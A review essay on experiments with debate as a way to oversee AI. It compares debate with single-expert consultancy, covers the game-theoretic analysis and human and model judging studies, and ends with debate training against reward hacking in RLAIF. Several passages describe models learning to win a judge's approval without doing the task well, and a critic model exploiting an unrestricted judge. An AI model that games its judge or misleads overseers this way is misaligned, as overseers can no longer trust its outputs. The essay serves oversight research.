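The year after the two-turn study, an NYU team that again included Bowman found that judges did better with two opposing debaters than with one unreliable adviser. Michael and colleagues ran the experiment from February to August 2023, using hard QuALITY questions with one correct option and one distractor. This time the judges couldn't see the story itself, only what the debaters wrote, including quotations that the software highlighted as verbatim.

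Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges: twelve undergraduates from NYU's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. Both debaters began with a statement written without seeing the other's. The judge then asked questions and said how likely each answer seemed, and the debaters responded. This continued until the judge chose to stop. The judge's score was

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

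where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gave the correct answer 90% lost about 0.15 points, and one who gave it 10% lost 3.3. Declaring 50% at the outset cost exactly 1 point. The rule rewards judges for reporting their real uncertainty, and the charge for extra rounds discourages them from drawing out the debate until they have seen much of the story.

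Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one expert, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. The judge knows which answer the expert is defending but not whether it is correct. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human approval, where a model may learn to sound right even when it is wrong. In both formats, the experts were either people or GPT-4, and the judges were always people.

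| Experts and format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the difference between the two GPT-4 formats was not. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it defended wrong answers poorly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did. Human debate was the only format in which the average judge scored better than they would have by declaring 50% confidence and stopping.

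### How solid is the ten-point difference?

habryka (2023) shared the paper on the AI Alignment Forum in *Debate helps supervise human experts*. One reader suggested that it was actually a negative result. The reader thought the effect was small and pointed out that only one of the comparisons was significant, and only barely. phone.spinning, one of the paper's authors, replied that more careful judges could easily have avoided many of the errors in debates, but that this did not seem true of the errors in consultancy. The author added that two of the team had judged 36 human debates between them without a mistake.

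The paper's analysis of errors gives this reply some support. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 25% they had stopped after one round. The most common problem in consultancy was that the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the errors. But the team classified the errors itself, and there were only about 25 in each format. Without the 36 perfect verdicts, accuracy in human debate would be about 79%, although removing the best judges from only one side of the comparison would be unfair.

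The evidence is fragile, as the reader said. When the team allowed for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487, and correcting for just one more comparison would raise it above the usual 0.05 threshold. The team also introduced consultancy only in June, after participants had practiced debate for months. The result was encouraging but needed replication.

### Why this does not reverse the 2022 result

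Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They hid the story from judges, let judges ask questions, and replaced freelance writers with mostly experienced debaters. They also chose questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer them. Any of these changes could have made the arguments more useful, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

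The comparison was also different, because the 2022 study measured how judges did with the quotations alone, while all four of Michael and colleagues' conditions included arguments.

Judges in human consultancy saw more of the story than judges in human debate (5.8% on average, against 3.5%), so the amount of quotation does not explain debate's advantage. But a dishonest consultant chooses every quotation to support the wrong answer, while a debate gives the judge quotations chosen by each side. This difference could account for some or even all of the ten points. Two opposing experts may help a judge more than one unreliable expert even if their arguments add nothing to the quotations, in which case both results would be correct.

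### Angelica Chen's return to debate

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, which Angelica Chen wrote with Xinyi Chen, Dean Foster and Elad Hazan at the end of 2023, treats debate as a repeated game in which each possible piece of text is a move. A reply made up of *n* binary choices allows *N* = 2ⁿ possible moves, and *n* can be in the hundreds or thousands, so no player could list every move or keep a score for each.

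Chen and colleagues measure a player's success by regret, the difference between what the player earned and what the best single move would have earned if played every time. They assume the player has an "oracle", a tool that can find the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. An AI model might serve as the oracle in a debate.

Always playing the best response to an opponent's past moves can go badly. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a first player who always shows the side the opponent has shown more often can be predicted and beaten every round. The first player can avoid this by adding a random amount to the tally for each side before picking the higher one. This makes the choice hard to predict when the tallies are close but rarely changes it when one side is far ahead, so the player still learns from experience.

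Noise helps enormously when there are many moves. No efficient method can in general avoid regret that grows with √*N* without noise, but with it, regret after *T* rounds grows only with √(*T* ln *N*), a result Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2005. For *n* = 1,000, √*N* is about 10¹⁵⁰, while ln *N* is only about 693. If each round is worth at most one point, the average regret would fall to about a tenth of a point after 70,000 rounds, ignoring a constant factor. Chen and colleagues contributed an efficient algorithm that also limits a second kind of regret, the amount a player could have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time it came up.

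They then tested whether noise helps in an actual debate. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions from the easier half of QuALITY, because it did too badly on the hard half. Only the debaters could see the story. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, and after each one the judge gave a probability for each answer. In the control condition, the models always chose the most likely next word. There were three variations:

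- **Noisy feedback:** each debater saw the judge's probabilities with a random error added.
- **Sampling:** the debaters chose their words partly at random.
- **Both:** the debaters had noisy feedback and also sampled their words.

All three variations produced more correct verdicts than the control, but the increase was significant only for the combination (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence because the test was one-tailed, meaning that it looked only for an improvement, and wasn't corrected for having tried three variations. An ordinary two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. The experiment also matches the theory only loosely, since the theorem concerns a player who learns over many rounds, while these debates had at most five. Random sampling might simply have made GPT-3.5's arguments more varied.

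The experiment compared one kind of debate with another, so it does not show whether debate helps a judge. The paper describes the 2022 study as a test of "single-turn AI debate" and credits "AI debates" with the improvement that Michael and colleagues found, but the debaters in both studies were people. Anyone relying on this summary would misunderstand what researchers had shown about AI debaters by then.

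### What hiding the text contributes

Two later studies suggest that debate succeeds on QuALITY partly because the debaters have information the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judge could not see. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge could see the whole problem. On those tasks, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer directly.

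*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* concludes that some of the gains on QuALITY may come from finding evidence rather than from checking claims better. The success of snippets in 2022 also supports this.

The choice of judge also affects how debate compares with consultancy. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael said that the model judge in an earlier consultancy experiment had accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. A judge that does this makes consultancy look worse than it needs to, and debate better by comparison. Michael's group then trained a judge to give more realistic probabilities, and debate was still the only method they tested in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate verdicts.

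Debate can also help when nothing is hidden from the judge. The 2026 experiments on code and logic puzzles used a fairer form of consultancy, in which a model defended its own answer instead of an assigned one. In the debate condition, a critic said whether it agreed with that answer and why. Debate was significantly better in three of five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two. There, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to repeat the critics' claims instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic who knows no more than the judge would help little.

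### Recent experiments with human judges

Newer studies have tested AI debaters on subjects people already have opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Judges first said whether a claim was true, then took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Afterwards, they answered again.

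Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Of the final 10.1-point difference, 6.9 points came from the gain with debate, 1.4 from the loss with consultancy, and 1.8 from a difference that existed before either began. Consultancy was especially bad for judges who were right at first and then met a consultant defending the wrong answer, as only 49.3% of them were still right afterwards. Much of debate's advantage thus came from protecting judges against being misled by a persuasive consultant. Among sceptical judges, debate's final advantage was only 4.7 points and was not significant.

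*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, reports a larger improvement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy.

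The debate group's initial accuracy was ten points below the consultancy group's and also below the 50% expected from guessing, so the debate group had more room to improve. With roughly 90 judges, its final accuracy of 57.6% is still within the range that guessing could produce. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate moved people towards the truth than that they ended up as reliable judges.

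Results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Accuracy also fell for all three small open-source models when they judged without added beliefs, though only one decline was significant.

A before-and-after gain includes the effects of everything in between, such as reading new facts and taking longer to think. Unlike the 2022 study, neither of these experiments had a group that received the debaters' evidence without their arguments.

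*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to having such a group. Its 192 participants answered two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could all question a language model before giving a final answer, and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is essentially a single-turn debate.

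Overall accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations with the model to 71% afterwards. People who had read the arguments finished at 73%, and people who hadn't read them finished at 69%. The arguments had no significant effect on how much accuracy improved. The model alone scored 75%. If everyone had read the arguments, researchers could easily have attributed to debate an improvement that came mostly from talking to the model.

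Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments did seem to help when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when oversight matters most. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs a separate test. They also found that people who had read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall. Their result is similar to that of the 2022 study, although both of their groups could question the model and neither had a fixed set of quotations.

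### Debate as a training signal

For debate to work as a training method, training on the judge's verdicts also has to make the debaters give better answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's judgments provide the reward for training another. Reward hacking occurs when the trained model learns to win the judge's approval without doing the task well.

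The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, the model wrote a solution as "Alice" and then a critique of it as "Bob". The judge voted eight times. If Alice got six votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the comparison version, the judge saw only Alice's solution. In these two versions, the team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

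Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy remained stable. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points because, without an answer key, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

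An extra turn in which Alice replied to Bob made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped when the team weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Replies may therefore be most useful to judges who cannot check a solution themselves, which would fit the finding in some other experiments that rebuttals did not help.

The method worked only with limits on the debaters. In early runs with no word limit on critiques, Bob learned to exploit the judge and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They have yet to test whether the benefits extend to tasks without checkable answers.
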